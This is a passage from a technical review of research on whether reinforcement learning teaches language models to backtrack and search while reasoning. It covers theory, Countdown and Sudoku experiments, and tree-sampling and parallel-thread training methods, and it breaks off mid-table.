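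But the examples did have to match their questions. When Cai and colleagues paired each question with the trace and answer of another, reinforcement learning almost completely failed. One of the resulting models only imitated backtracking. It wrote that it would go back to step 2 and continued from there, but its final answer didn't match the steps it had just written. Valmeekam and colleagues' maze models, by contrast, learned well from mismatched traces, but those examples still ended in the right path for the maze.

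Cai and colleagues also tested competition mathematics, where a 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 25.7% after training on examples with one backtrack and 20.8% after training on examples with none. But a much stronger model had rewritten the solutions to add the backtracks, and the rewriting may have helped in other ways.

### What can "already present" mean?

The evidence so far is consistent with the conclusion that reinforcement learning amplifies branching where it already occurs and increases the reward. The strength of that conclusion depends on how often a behaviour must occur to count as present.

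Gandhi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that appear in successful rollouts. Their run used 256 puzzles per step and four rollouts per puzzle, so 250 steps produced 256,000 rollouts. Without amplification, a behaviour that appeared in one rollout in 1,000 would occur about 256 times in the run, while one that appeared in one in a million would have only a 23% chance of occurring at all.

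Rare behaviours also grow slowly at first. As an earlier section showed, if a share s of rollouts backtrack, a backtracking rollout beats the group's mean reward by (1 − s)(p_b − p_n) on average, where p_b and p_n are the success rates with and without backtracking. Suppose a single parameter, the log-odds of backtracking, controls the behaviour. The average push on that parameter is then

s(1 − s)(p_b − p_n)

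If the benefit is the same, the push at s = 0.001 is only about 1/250 of the push at s = 0.5. A behaviour can therefore raise the reward a lot and still hardly spread within a short run, which could be what happened to Llama.

The exception among Kou and colleagues' 18 runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, over a hundred times as often, mostly to correct itself. Kou and colleagues suspect the habit was latent in the base model, perhaps because its pretraining included reasoning traces. The word stayed rare when the same recipe was used on a larger Qwen3 base model, so the outcome is hard to predict from the recipe alone.

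A behaviour can also become more likely before it appears in a successful attempt. In Setlur and colleagues' account, penalties for stopping at a wrong answer can have this effect. Wei and Kim's small model learned to retreat without examples, though it already continued a retreat one time in six by chance.

A behavior described as "already present" before reinforcement learning may appear in half of a model's traces, appear once in several hundred thousand tokens, or merely have a probability above zero, which is true of any text.

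### Controlling what a model has read

The test proposed in the previous section applies reinforcement learning to a base model with no SFT on search traces. To settle where branching comes from, the test would also need a model whose pretraining data contains a known amount of search. Ordinary base models are pretrained on text too large and varied for that amount to be known. The chess models had known data, but SFT had already taught them to write trees.

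In *Stream of Search*, Gandhi and colleagues trained a small model from scratch only on written-out Countdown searches, so they knew exactly which strategies it had seen. They then trained two improved versions. Repeated SFT on the model's own correct traces raised accuracy by about 5 points, and a form of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and short searches raised it by about 6. Both versions made fewer arithmetic errors and visited fewer states before reaching a solution. They also solved about 4% of a set of puzzles that none of the twelve original strategies could solve. The version trained by reinforcement learning resembled those strategies less than before. Once imitation has taught a model to search, reward can therefore change how it searches as well as how often.

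Qin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on Countdown and Sudoku, some on depth-first searches and others on the same kind of solution with every dead end removed, and then applied GRPO to both. The models trained on searches improved consistently and found new search strategies. Those trained only on direct solutions did better when given one attempt but worse when given many, the pattern expected from sharpening.

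Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a decisive test, and it favours earlier training as the source of branching. But it compares a model trained only on examples of search with one trained on none, and large base models fall in between. We also can't tell from Qin and colleagues' accuracy results whether GRPO produced an occasional branch in the models that started without any.

A fuller version would train several base models on the same mathematics and vary only the share of documents that contain backtracking, for example none, one in a million, one in a thousand and one in ten. All would then get the same reinforcement learning, with an objective free of length bias, and a program would extract the branches from their traces. The models would also need enough mathematical skill to earn some reward, and they would have to learn it separately from reasoning traces. This is difficult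 in practice. After pretraining, OLMo-3 solved 0.1% of MATH500, and the stage that made it competent also introduced reasoning traces.

If the model with no backtracking in its data learned to return to intermediate results, the reward would have created the behaviour. If only models with more than a certain share of backtracking in their data learned it, that share would be the minimum needed to count the behaviour as "already present".

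## When does branching beat independent attempts?

GRPO reinforces branching only where it raises the chance of a correct answer within the token limit, regardless of the base model's training data. Whether GRPO can teach a model to search therefore depends partly on the problems and on how well the model can use its failed attempts to guide later ones.

Independent attempts work well on problems that a model already solves fairly often. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that beyond these problems, each newly solved one often takes exponentially more computation. A search can avoid this growth if the model can use each failure to decide where to look next.

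### Twenty steps with two options each

In the earlier example of a 20-step solution, the model gets each step right half the time. If each step offers two options, one of them right, a model making independent attempts needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 tries on average.

Now suppose that after every failure the model learns which step went wrong first, and never again takes the option it took there. Only 20 wrong options lead off the right path, one at each step, and each failure eliminates one of them. The model can fail at most 20 times, so it needs at most 21 attempts.

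The average depends on where the model resumes. If it backtracks, it keeps the steps before the mistake, takes the other option and continues from there. If it restarts and remembers only its mistakes, it has to guess again at every step where its first guess was right.

| Method | Average attempts | Average steps written |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 1,048,576 | about 21 million |
| Restarts that avoid known mistakes | 19.4 | 388 |
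| Backtracking to the earliest mistake | 11 | 125 |

Both kinds of search need far fewer tokens than independent attempts, but under a token limit one can succeed much more often than the other. If each step takes 50 tokens and a trace is limited to 8,000, the trace can have at most 160 steps. The backtracking model finds the solution within that limit about 90% of the time, and the restarting model about 0.02% of the time. On such a problem, a reward for correct answers would strongly favour backtracking over restarts, provided the model could tell which step was wrong.

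### Reweighting after each failure

Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, turn this idea into a theorem. Their account of in-context search has three parts:

- **A prior.** The base model gives each possible next step a probability, depending on the steps so far. Independent attempts are draws from this prior.
- **Reflection.** After a failed attempt, the model marks one step as wrong. The most useful step to mark is the earliest wrong one, after which no correct solution is possible.
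- **Reweighting.** Each mark makes the model less likely to take the same step from the same point again.

The reweighting follows this rule:

```
ℓ(a | h, C) = ℓ₀(a | h) − η · n(h, a)
```

Here h is the steps so far, a is a possible next step, and C is the text in the model's context, including failed attempts and the marks on them. ℓ₀ is the base model's logit for the step (its log-probability before normalisation), n(h, a) is the number of times the model has marked the step, and η is the strength of each mark.

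Each mark divides a step's weight relative to the alternatives by e^η. Suppose η is 1.39, so that each mark divides the weight by 4, and the base model takes the right step only once in 1,000 tries and the same wrong step otherwise. Getting past this point then takes about 1,000 independent attempts. But five marks on the wrong step divide its weight by 4⁵ = 1,024, which makes the two steps about equally likely. In the 20-step example, a single mark rules an option out, so η is effectively infinite.

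The theorem covers problems with solutions of up to n steps and at most W options per step. It has three conditions:

1. From any point on a correct path, the base model takes a correct next step with probability at least γ.
2. Once the same early mistake has appeared in m_r failed attempts, reflection identifies it with probability at least p_r. When reflection misses the earliest mistake, it marks a later step on the same wrong path, never a correct step.
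3. The model follows the reweighting rule and never resumes from a point that lies beyond a step it has marked.

If there is one correct solution, the search then finds it with probability at least 1 − δ within this many attempts:

```
T = Õ( nW·m_r  +  (nW / (p_r·η))·log(1/γ)  +  (1/p_r²)·log(1/δ) )
```

The Õ notation leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors. If the other quantities stay fixed, the number of attempts needed with branching grows roughly in proportion to n, while the number of independent attempts needed can grow exponentially. The proof generalises the counting in the example. At most nW wrong options lead off the correct path, and each becomes negligible after enough marks. Because marks accumulate, reflection doesn't have to be right most of the time. In an extension of the theorem, it can even mark correct steps by mistake, as long as it marks each one only a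 limited number of times.

The bound also grows with the number of correct solutions, although extra solutions make independent attempts easier. The theorem therefore supports search most clearly when a problem has few solutions and each takes many steps. The theorem is stated in terms of attempts rather than tokens, so it doesn't guarantee that the search will fit in a trace.

### When reflection comes too late

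In the same paper, Wolf and colleagues conclude that search can have no asymptotic advantage over independent attempts, meaning none that grows with the length of the problem. This happens when reflection can mark only steps in the second half of a trace until it has ruled out every wrong step there, and each early wrong turn leaves at least two ways to continue. They prove that the probability of getting the first step right then stays the same through the first 2^(n/2) failed attempts, where n is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is 1,024 failures. Each mark rules out one continuation of a wrong turn and leaves the wrong turn as likely as before.

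In the most extreme case, the only feedback is that the final answer was wrong. Each failure then rules out one of 1,048,576 possible traces. Avoiding repeats halves the average number of attempts to about 524,000, which is still too many to be practical.

The proof concerns only the first step, so less extreme cases are better than the general conclusion suggests. For example, a model might be able to identify the earliest mistake in steps 11 to 20 but never a mistake in steps 1 to 10. It has to get the first ten steps right by luck, which happens once in 1,024 attempts, but it can learn the rest. Even if it restarts after every failure, it needs roughly 10,000 attempts instead of a million. The number of attempts still grows exponentially with the length of the problem, but more slowly.

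Another extension of the theorem covers cases where the step that reflection marks can come up to Δ steps after the earliest mistake. The main term of the bound grows by a factor of 1 + W + … + W^Δ. With two options per step, this factor is 15 for a delay of three steps and 2,047 for a delay of ten. A short delay is tolerable, but a long one removes most of the benefit of searching.

### Would reward produce the same rule?

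Wei and Kim proved that a small model can learn from reward to backtrack from a dead end. Wolf and colleagues instead ask how a model should use reflections it already has. They fix the first t attempts and their marks, then look for the best way to write the next one. They assume that each mark is correct with probability p_r above one half, that errors in the marks are independent, and that a mark gives no information about the other options.

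Bayes' rule then gives the same reweighting, with η = log(p_r / (1 − p_r)). If marks are correct 80% of the time, η is log 4, or 1.39, as in the earlier calculation. Wolf and colleagues offer this as an idealised picture of one stage of RLVR, in which a model learns to add another attempt to its trace. They say it doesn't model the full training process.

The idealisation also changes the objective. "Best" here means giving the correct trace the highest expected log-probability, so the model writes each trace in proportion to its chance of being correct. If, given the evidence, one trace has a 60% chance of being correct and another 40%, the model writes the first 60% of the time. But with a reward of 1 or 0 for a single further attempt, the model would do best to write the first trace every time. The result also assumes fairly reliable marks, so it can't explain how training would produce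 them. It does make it plausible that a model would learn reweighting once it can find its own mistakes.

A model can also learn to search without reinforcement learning. The paper proves that a model trained to imitate efficient searches closely enough will succeed nearly as often as they do.

### What real traces look like

To test reflection, Wolf and colleagues inserted one error into each chain of arithmetic or solution to an equation, and asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct to find the earliest wrong step. The model sometimes found the exact step and sometimes pointed to a later one. This gives limited support to the assumption about reflection. Unlike the miscalculations in this test, a step in a hard problem can be valid and still lead nowhere.

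They then tested two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on AIME 2025. They cut each trace about every 1,000 tokens, told the model to answer immediately, and sampled 100 answers at each cut. The share of correct answers generally rose toward 1, with some reversals, in traces that ended correctly, but stayed low and fluctuated in traces that ended wrongly. In successful traces, most changes in this share from one "wait" to the next were small, some were negative and a few were large gains.

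This pattern fits the theory, but it would also appear without any search. A straight chain that reaches the right answer also makes that answer more likely as it goes along, because less work remains. Because the researchers grouped traces by how they ended, the successful ones had to finish with a high share of correct answers.

The theory's third condition often fails in practice. Wolf and colleagues counted how many failed AIME traces resumed from a point the model had already found to be wrong. With ordinary random sampling, 48% of failed traces did this in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 38% in the 7-billion one and 28% in a 14-billion one. At temperature 0, the figures were 83%, 52% and 44%. This kind of unsystematic exploration, which Lu and colleagues describe, undermines the expected savings.

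### Second attempts with the first in view

None of those tests compares search with independent attempts. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for whole solutions. The researchers sampled solutions independently or had the model answer again with earlier solutions in view, typically by telling it "Please re-answer." The models included Qwen3, models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5.

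For the same number of solutions, independent attempts did better on AIME 2025 and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The researchers tested three possible reasons:

- **Choosing among answers.** Independent attempts had the benefit of a majority vote or a best-of-N choice. Giving sequential attempts the same benefit didn't close the gap.
- **Longer input.** Adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before a programming problem left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy about the same (63.2%, compared with 62.2% without it).
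- **Less exploration.** With earlier solutions in view, models wrote much shorter reasoning and often repeated themselves. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, Gemini 2.5 Flash's programming solutions had an average similarity of 0.877 when independent and 0.966 when each followed all the earlier ones.

On an AIME problem with the answer 735, Qwen3-14B's seventh and eighth solutions both gave 147, using the same false argument about cubes. Gu and colleagues conclude that lack of exploration is a main cause of the gap. Their evidence is good, but their comparison favours independent attempts in one respect, because later solutions in a sequence used less reasoning and so an equal number of solutions didn't mean equal computation.

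Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, held the token budget equal and got the opposite result. Across five open models and three benchmarks, chains that built on earlier attempts beat majority voting over independent ones in 95.6% of configurations. The different budgets may explain part of the disagreement. In both studies, the model revised finished attempts, so neither shows what happens when it returns to an intermediate step.

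### Countdown and Sudoku at equal compute

Qin and colleagues compared backtracking with independent attempts, using the small models from the previous section. The backtracking models, trained on depth-first searches, wrote one long trace per puzzle. The direct models, trained on solutions without dead ends, made many short attempts per puzzle and got credit if any attempt was correct.

They counted arithmetic operations instead of tokens to make the comparison fair. Each new token in a transformer attends to all the tokens before it, so long traces require disproportionately more computation. A trace of 4,096 tokens involves about eight times as many pairs of tokens as eight separate traces of 512.

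At equal compute, independent attempts won on Countdown and backtracking won on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the depth of the search tree. Countdown with four numbers takes only three operations, while their hard Sudoku puzzles left 50 to 60 cells to fill. They tested this by changing the depth of each puzzle:

- In a deeper version of Countdown, the player had to reach one target with the first four numbers and then use that result with three more to reach another. The advantage of independent attempts shrank and in some cases reversed.
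- In an easier version of Sudoku, ten more cells were already full. The advantage of backtracking shrank for a 38-million-parameter model, but the result for a 17-million-parameter one was unclear.

The effect of depth agrees with the 20-step example, since each extra decision makes a straight chain less likely to succeed by luck. Mistakes may also become apparent earlier in Sudoku than in Countdown. A wrong digit can leave another cell with no legal digit long before the board is full, which rules out every completion of that board. In Countdown, a bad first operation usually isn't apparent until the last number has been used.

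The training searches also differed in quality. The depth-first program, which used a rule of thumb to skip unpromising branches, solved only 57% of the Countdown puzzles but about 98% of the Sudoku ones. On Countdown, larger backtracking models did no better than small ones, while larger direct models kept improving. The backtracking models were apparently copying a mediocre search almost as well as possible, so their worse results on Countdown are weaker evidence against backtracking than they first seem.

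### What GRPO changed

If imitation was limiting the backtracking model, rewarding correct answers should improve it. Qin and colleagues applied GRPO to both kinds of Countdown model, reusing the puzzles from the models' earlier training. The backtracking model had solved 51% of test puzzles with up to 4,096 tokens. After GRPO, it solved nearly 70%, compared with 57% for the program it had learned from. The number of dead ends it explored on each puzzle also no longer closely matched the program's, which suggests that it had found new search strategies.

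GRPO instead made the direct model more reliable on puzzles it could already solve. After GRPO, the model solved about 41% of test puzzles in a single attempt, but before GRPO it could already solve all of those puzzles within 64 attempts.

Even after improving with GRPO, the backtracking model only roughly matched the direct model's pre-GRPO performance when the direct model used the same compute for many independent attempts. On a puzzle as shallow as Countdown, better search still wasn't clearly preferable to repeated guessing. Qin and colleagues didn't run GRPO on Sudoku, where backtracking already had the advantage and where GRPO's effect on search would be most interesting.

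### Abandoned branches and wrong answers

A search that leaves its dead ends in view may also pay for them later. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, studied ten reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, with 16 traces per question. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a graph of its steps and mark the attempts that the trace abandoned. From this they calculated the *failed-step fraction*:

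failed-step fraction = steps in abandoned branches / all steps

The depth-first Countdown trace has seven operations, four of them in abandoned branches, so its fraction of failed operations is 57%. The straight chain for the same puzzle has a fraction of zero, although both traces reach a correct answer. "Failed" means only that the trace gave up on a branch, so a trace with a fraction of zero can still give a wrong answer.

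Feng and colleagues compared traces for the same question and found that a lower failed-step fraction correlated with higher accuracy for every model on both sets of questions. This fraction predicted accuracy more consistently than trace length or the share of text spent reviewing earlier steps. Shorter traces were also usually more accurate. Abandoned branches may not fully explain this, since Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) argue in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* that even a chain with no wrong turns can have too many steps.

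Feng and colleagues also sampled 64 traces per AIME 2025 problem and picked the one with the lowest fraction. This raised accuracy by roughly 5% to 13% over a random pick. The result shows only that the fraction is a useful predictor. They call it causal evidence, but as with changes of approach, a model may abandon more branches because it has already gone wrong.

Their second experiment changes the text itself, so it is a better test of cause. They took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and cut each one off after an abandoned branch. The model then continued eight times from three versions of the remaining text: with the branch, without it, and with a short summary in its place. These are the shares of continuations that reached the correct answer:

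| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the branch helped in every case, by 8 to 14 points. But all these traces had ended in a wrong answer, so their text was probably worse than usual, and removing almost any part of it might have helped a little. Repeating the experiment on correct traces, or removing steps that weren't abandoned, would show how much of the gain is specific to failed branches.

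### How a failed branch can mislead

According to the theory, a failed attempt should help the next one, but this experiment suggests that having a failed attempt in context makes success less likely. Both can be true, because the theory assumes that a failure affects later attempts only by making the marked step less likely. In a real model, the failed text can also make similar text more likely. The repeated answers in Gu and colleagues' study and the loops on AIME are signs of this.

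In the reweighting rule, η would then be small or even negative. Wolf and colleagues prove that if reflection raises the probability of a wrong step, the chance of a correct solution falls. A failed branch therefore helps only if it does more to steer the model away from its mistakes than to make the model repeat them. The summaries record that a branch failed but drop most of its text. They usually recovered most of the gain from removing the branch, which suggests that the text caused much of the harm. But they never did better than removal, so these models got no measurable benefit from information about what had failed.

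The failed-step fraction also partly reflects how soon a model abandons wrong turns. Suppose two traces each make five wrong turns on the way to a 20-step solution. If the first abandons each wrong turn after one step, 5 of its 25 steps (20%) are in failed branches. If the second abandons each after six steps, 30 of its 50 steps (60%) are. According to the theory, the first trace is the better search, although both contain the same number of branches.

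The theory depends on how long the model takes to recognise a mistake after making it. Feng and colleagues found almost no correlation between accuracy and the depth of the first failed step. This seems to conflict with the theory, but depth records only how far into the solution the failed step occurs. To test the theory directly, researchers would have to measure the delay between making a mistake and recognising it, for instance on Countdown or Sudoku, where a program can determine exactly when a solution becomes impossible. They could then check whether GRPO shortens the delay.

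## Training methods that build branching in

In most of the training runs described so far, the model could branch or not, and the reward determined whether branching persisted. Other methods build branching into either the sampling of rollouts or the format of a single output. In *tree sampling*, a program has the model continue several times from the same partial solution. Training can then compare the continuations, which changes how the model gets credit. *Branching formats* change what the model writes, adding markers that show where a line of reasoning starts or which earlier state it continues from.

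### Tree sampling step by step

*TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces separate rollouts with trees. A "step" is the text between two forks.

1. The model writes M complete responses to a question. Each one starts a tree.
2. In each tree, a program picks the N tokens that the model considered least likely when it wrote them. It skips tokens near the end of a response.
3. From just before each of these tokens, the model writes T new continuations, all the way to a final answer.
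4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for L rounds, which gives each tree 1 + N·L·T complete responses.
5. A program checks every answer. The value V of a step is the share of correct answers among the responses that pass through it.
6. The training signal for the step adds its gain over the whole question to its gain over the step before it:

```
R = [ (V − V_root) + (V − V_parent) ] / √(number of responses through the step)
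```

V_root is the share of correct answers for the whole question, and V_parent is the value of the preceding step.

In the main runs, M was 6, N was 2, L was 1 and T was 2, which gave 30 responses per question. These used about as many tokens as 16 independent responses, because the model generates each shared beginning only once.

Suppose the model samples two trees for the earlier Countdown puzzle (2, 3, 7 and 8, target 50), each with one fork. The first tree starts with 7 × 8 = 56 and forks into the three continuations from the earlier example. The second starts with 7 + 8 = 15 and also forks into three, but no solution exists from there. One of the six responses is correct, so V_root is about 0.17.

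| Step | Responses | V | Gain over question | Gain over parent | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 8 = 56 | 3 | 0.33 | +0.17 | +0.17 | +0.19 |
| then 2 × 3 = 6, 56 − 6 = 50 | 1 | 1 | +0.83 | +0.67 | +1.50 |
| then 56 + 3 = 59, 59 − 2 = 57 | 1 | 0 | −0.17 | −0.33 | −0.50 |
| then 56 − 2 = 54, 54 − 3 = 51 | 1 | 0 | −0.17 | −0.33 | −0.50 |
| 7 + 8 = 15 | 3 | 0 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| then any continuation | 1 | 0 | −0.17 | 0 | −0.17 |

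The good opening, 7 × 8, gets a positive signal even in the two responses that went on to fail. The continuations after 7 + 8 get a milder penalty than the failed ones after 7 × 8, because the opening had already spoiled the attempt. Ordinary GRPO can also credit a shared opening, as Sullivan and Koller showed, but only where rollouts happen to coincide, which is mostly near the start. Tree sampling creates this overlap deliberately, and can do so deep inside a long trace.

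The other tree methods differ mainly in where they fork. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TreeRPO*, cut the text into segments of at most 384 tokens and sample eight continuations at each cut, to a depth of three. A segment's value is the average of its children's values, and training compares it only with its siblings. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, developed Tree-GRPO for agents, models that work through a task in many steps and can use tools such as a search engine. Its branches start only between complete agent steps. According to *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), the program picks the branching points at random. It then normalises each rollout's reward twice, once within its tree and once across all the trees, and adds the results, because a tree with few branches gives an unreliable average.

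### More answers per trace, not more traces

A tree also reduces the noise in a trace's score. In the paper where they measure how often the same reasoning leads to both right and wrong answers, Wang and colleagues also study the simplest possible tree. Their method, GRPO-MA ("multi-answer"), samples K traces, then M answers for each trace, and takes the average reward of those answers as the trace's value.

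Suppose a trace leads to the right answer 70% of the time. With one answer, its score is either 0 or 1, and the standard error is 0.46. Four answers reduce the error to 0.23, and sixteen to 0.11. Sampling more traces gives a better estimate of the group's average, but no further information about this trace. For large K, Wang and colleagues find that the variance of the trace's advantage approaches

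σ² / (M · σ_π²)

where σ² is the variance in reward among the answers to that trace and σ_π² is the variance in true success rates among traces. K has dropped out, so the noise never falls below this level unless M grows. The formula is a first-order approximation that becomes accurate as M increases, so it is least exact for ordinary GRPO, where M is 1.

In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, training with four traces and four answers per trace matched or slightly outperformed training with sixteen traces and one answer per trace, and used much less computation. It was also steadier, with fewer sudden jumps in the size of the updates.

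GRPO-MA branches only after the reasoning section ends, so every token in that section still shares one score. The method better estimates how useful a trace was overall, but it can't distinguish a useful backtrack from a useless one within the trace. That requires branching inside the reasoning, as TreeRL and TreeRPO do.

### What a model learns at a fork

Ji and colleagues prove, under a simplifying assumption, that comparing rollouts within a tree amounts to learning preferences between steps. Suppose two continuations start from the same point, and one succeeds while the other fails. The update is then

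p_win · p_loss · (∇ log p_win − ∇ log p_loss)

Here p_win and p_loss are the model's probabilities for the two continuations, and ∇ log p is the direction of parameter change that makes a continuation more likely. The update raises the probability of the successful continuation and lowers that of the failed one, most strongly when both probabilities are substantial.

The sampling program explores the branches, and the model learns which one to take. It gets no reward for writing both. After enough training on the Countdown tree above, it should go directly from 56 to 2 × 3 = 6, and its trace would be a straight chain.

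Tree sampling could still reinforce backtracking if a fork fell in the right place. Suppose the program forked just after "59 − 2 = 57. Not 50." One continuation might stop and answer 57, while another returned to 56 and solved the puzzle. Comparing the two would reward the return to 56 without also rewarding the dead end before it. But TreeRL rarely allows this comparison at the end of a response, because Hou and colleagues exclude the last tokens as fork points. They do this so that the model explores different lines of reasoning and doesn't just revisit an answer. The choice between stopping at a wrong answer and trying again often comes in that part of the text.

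High uncertainty is also an imperfect guide to where a fork would be informative. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *BRIAR* that a model may be unsure how to word a check long after the answer is settled. They prove that if a share V of the continuations from some point succeed, the variance in the value of the next step is at most V(1 − V). At V = 0.5 the limit is 0.25, but at V = 0.95 it is under 0.05, so a fork there would provide little information. Their method therefore forks where some continuations succeed and others fail.

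### Shorter traces and less variety

Most measurements suggest that tree sampling does not make models search longer in their traces. In *TreeRPO*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with tree sampling wrote outputs 18.1% shorter on average than the same model trained with GRPO, and its accuracy was 2.9 points higher. The reduction ranged from 15.3% to 22.3% across four mathematics benchmarks. The paper includes two answers to a simple inequality, neither of which branches. The shorter answer is shorter because it restates less, not because it searches less.

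The accuracy comparison is not entirely fair, because the tree-trained model learned from far more text than the GRPO model. GRPO sampled eight responses per question, with at most 1,152 tokens each. A full tree with eight branches at each of three levels contains 584 segments, which could take about 24 times as many tokens, though many branches probably ended early. The low length limit also gave both models little room to search within a written response.

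*BRIAR* tests several methods on a larger model with longer traces. The results for Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged over five benchmarks, were as follows:

| Method | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.9% | 3,690 |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.6% | 3,410 |
| DAPO | 43.7% | 3,380 |
| DAPO with compute matched | 45.1% | 3,420 |
| TreeRPO | 45.3% | 2,910 |
| TreeRL | 46.0% | 2,970 |

The shorter outputs are therefore not limited to one small model. The length bias in GRPO's formula can't fully explain them either, since Dr. GRPO removes that bias and still produced about 3,400 tokens. The accuracy gains are less robust, since TreeRPO's lead was 0.2 points and TreeRL's was 0.9 once DAPO had the same amount of computation.

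BRIAR shortened responses by 28.7% compared with DAPO, but the paper reports that its rate of recovery after an error rose by a factor of 4.1. This is the most encouraging result here for the idea that tree sampling can teach a model to search, though a recovery may be either a restart or a return to an intermediate step.

Tree sampling also seems to narrow what a model writes. In *GraphPO* (2026), entropy fell fastest during training with tree-based methods, more slowly with independent rollouts, and most slowly with the paper's own method. *GraphPO* attributes this to tree-based methods comparing many continuations of the same beginning, so that training quickly amplifies the few with the highest rewards. But none of these tree-sampling studies measured how many branches a single trace contains.

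In the same runs, responses under Tree-GRPO first became shorter and then longer. *GraphPO* attributes the later growth to deeper trees, which give the model more chances to reach a correct answer but also reward redundant steps. It therefore merges branches whose partial solutions mean nearly the same thing, and favours the shorter route to each merged state. In the Countdown tree, for example, computing 2 × 3 before 7 × 8 gives the same two numbers, 6 and 56, as computing them in the opposite order, but an ordinary tree would explore both branches separately.

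Nearly all the reported gains come from the groups that invented the methods. Hou and colleagues found that TreeRL beat independent sampling by 2.9 points with a 14-billion-parameter model and by 1.3 points with a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Both methods generated about the same number of tokens, but TreeRL trained on 480 responses per update and the baseline on 256. In *GraphPO*'s tests on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, TreeRL beat DAPO by only 0.5 to 1.0 points. *GraphPO* proposes a rival method, so it may not have tuned TreeRL as carefully. Still, this result and *BRIAR*'s suggest a real advantage of about one point over a strong baseline on small models.

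### Outputs with parallel threads

A branching format can also let a model work on several branches at once. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) describes the general scheme, in which the model writes normally until it issues a "spawn" command, which starts several threads from the text so far. The threads can't access one another's text. At a "join" command, their results return to the main text, and the model continues from there.

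Threads of this kind are branches without in-context search, because between the spawn and the join they are independent attempts that share a beginning. If one thread shows that 56 + 3 leads nowhere, the others can't use that result until they have finished.

*Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (2025) taught this behaviour on Countdown. SFT introduced the threads, and reinforcement learning then trained the process end to end. The model solved 83.4% of the puzzles. It had no pretraining on ordinary text, so the experiment can't show whether a pretrained model would start using threads without examples. The paper proposes testing this next.

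In *Parallel-R1*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base to branch when solving competition mathematics problems. In their format, a parallel block contains several separate paths and ends with a summary. Pretraining text rarely contains such blocks, so the model needed examples. A stronger model, prompted to write in this format, produced valid examples for 83.7% of GSM8K's grade-school problems but for none of the problems in a harder set. Zheng and colleagues therefore used SFT on the easy problems to teach the model the format, and reinforcement learning on hard ones to teach the model to use it.

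They then varied the reward for a version of the model in which the paths couldn't read one another:

| Training | Outputs with a parallel block | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 95.6% | 5.2% | 41.7% | 71.5% |
| Then reward for accuracy | 13.6% | 17.7% | 69.7% | 82.6% |
| Then reward for parallel blocks | 80.3% | 17.7% | 59.4% | 81.7% |
| Then the two alternating | 63.0% | 19.0% | 67.5% | 84.5% |

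After SFT, nearly every output contained a parallel block, but training with a reward for correct answers removed most of them. If such a reward generally favoured branching, we would expect the opposite. The result may be specific to this format, though. The SFT examples used parallel blocks even on easy problems that didn't need them, so many of the blocks that disappeared may have been useless.

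The average position of the remaining blocks also shifted steadily during training, from early in the output towards the end. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model first used parallel paths to explore and later used them to check an answer it already had. They support this with one example from early in training and one from late. Position alone is weak evidence of a change in purpose. If the model dropped its early blocks and kept its late ones, the average position would move later even though no block had changed its function. But a move towards late checking would agree with the findings of *First Try Matters*.

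Forced branching may help during training even if the model later branches less. In another run, Zheng and colleagues alternated the two rewards for 200 steps and then rewarded accuracy alone. Parallel blocks became less common, while accuracy on AIME 2025 rose to a peak of 25.6%. Ordinary GRPO on the same problems ended at 14.8%. They describe the parallel blocks as a scaffold for exploration, which is close to the role of forks in tree sampling.

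That gain should be discounted somewhat. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and choosing the best point in a run by its test score inflates the result. The GRPO baseline also had no SFT on the stronger model's solutions, so some of the improvement could come from training on those solutions rather than from the parallel blocks in them. A baseline trained on the same solutions written as straight chains would have separated the two effects.

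### Marking where each step continues from

The most informative experiment for the dispute changes only how a model records its search. Kang, Teh and Lee (2026), in *LinTree*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on searches in three kinds of puzzle: rearranging stacks of blocks, finding a way across a grid with obstacles, and Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares. They wrote out each search in two formats. Both record the action and the resulting state, but one also adds a *parent pointer*, a number that identifies the state the step continues from. Part of the depth-first Countdown trace would look like this:

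```
Without pointers                  With pointers

7 × 8   → 56, 2, 3                from 0:  7 × 8   → state 1: 56, 2, 3
56 + 3  → 59, 2                   from 1:  56 + 3  → state 2: 59, 2
59 − 2  → 57                      from 2:  59 − 2  → state 3: 57
2 × 3   → 6, 56                   from 1:  2 × 3   → state 4: 6, 56
```

Training was otherwise the same, with SFT on 20,000 searches per puzzle type and then GRPO. The reward was 1 for a valid search with a correct plan, less a small penalty for each step of the search. These are the success rates, with the average number of search steps in brackets:

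| | Blocks | Grid | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
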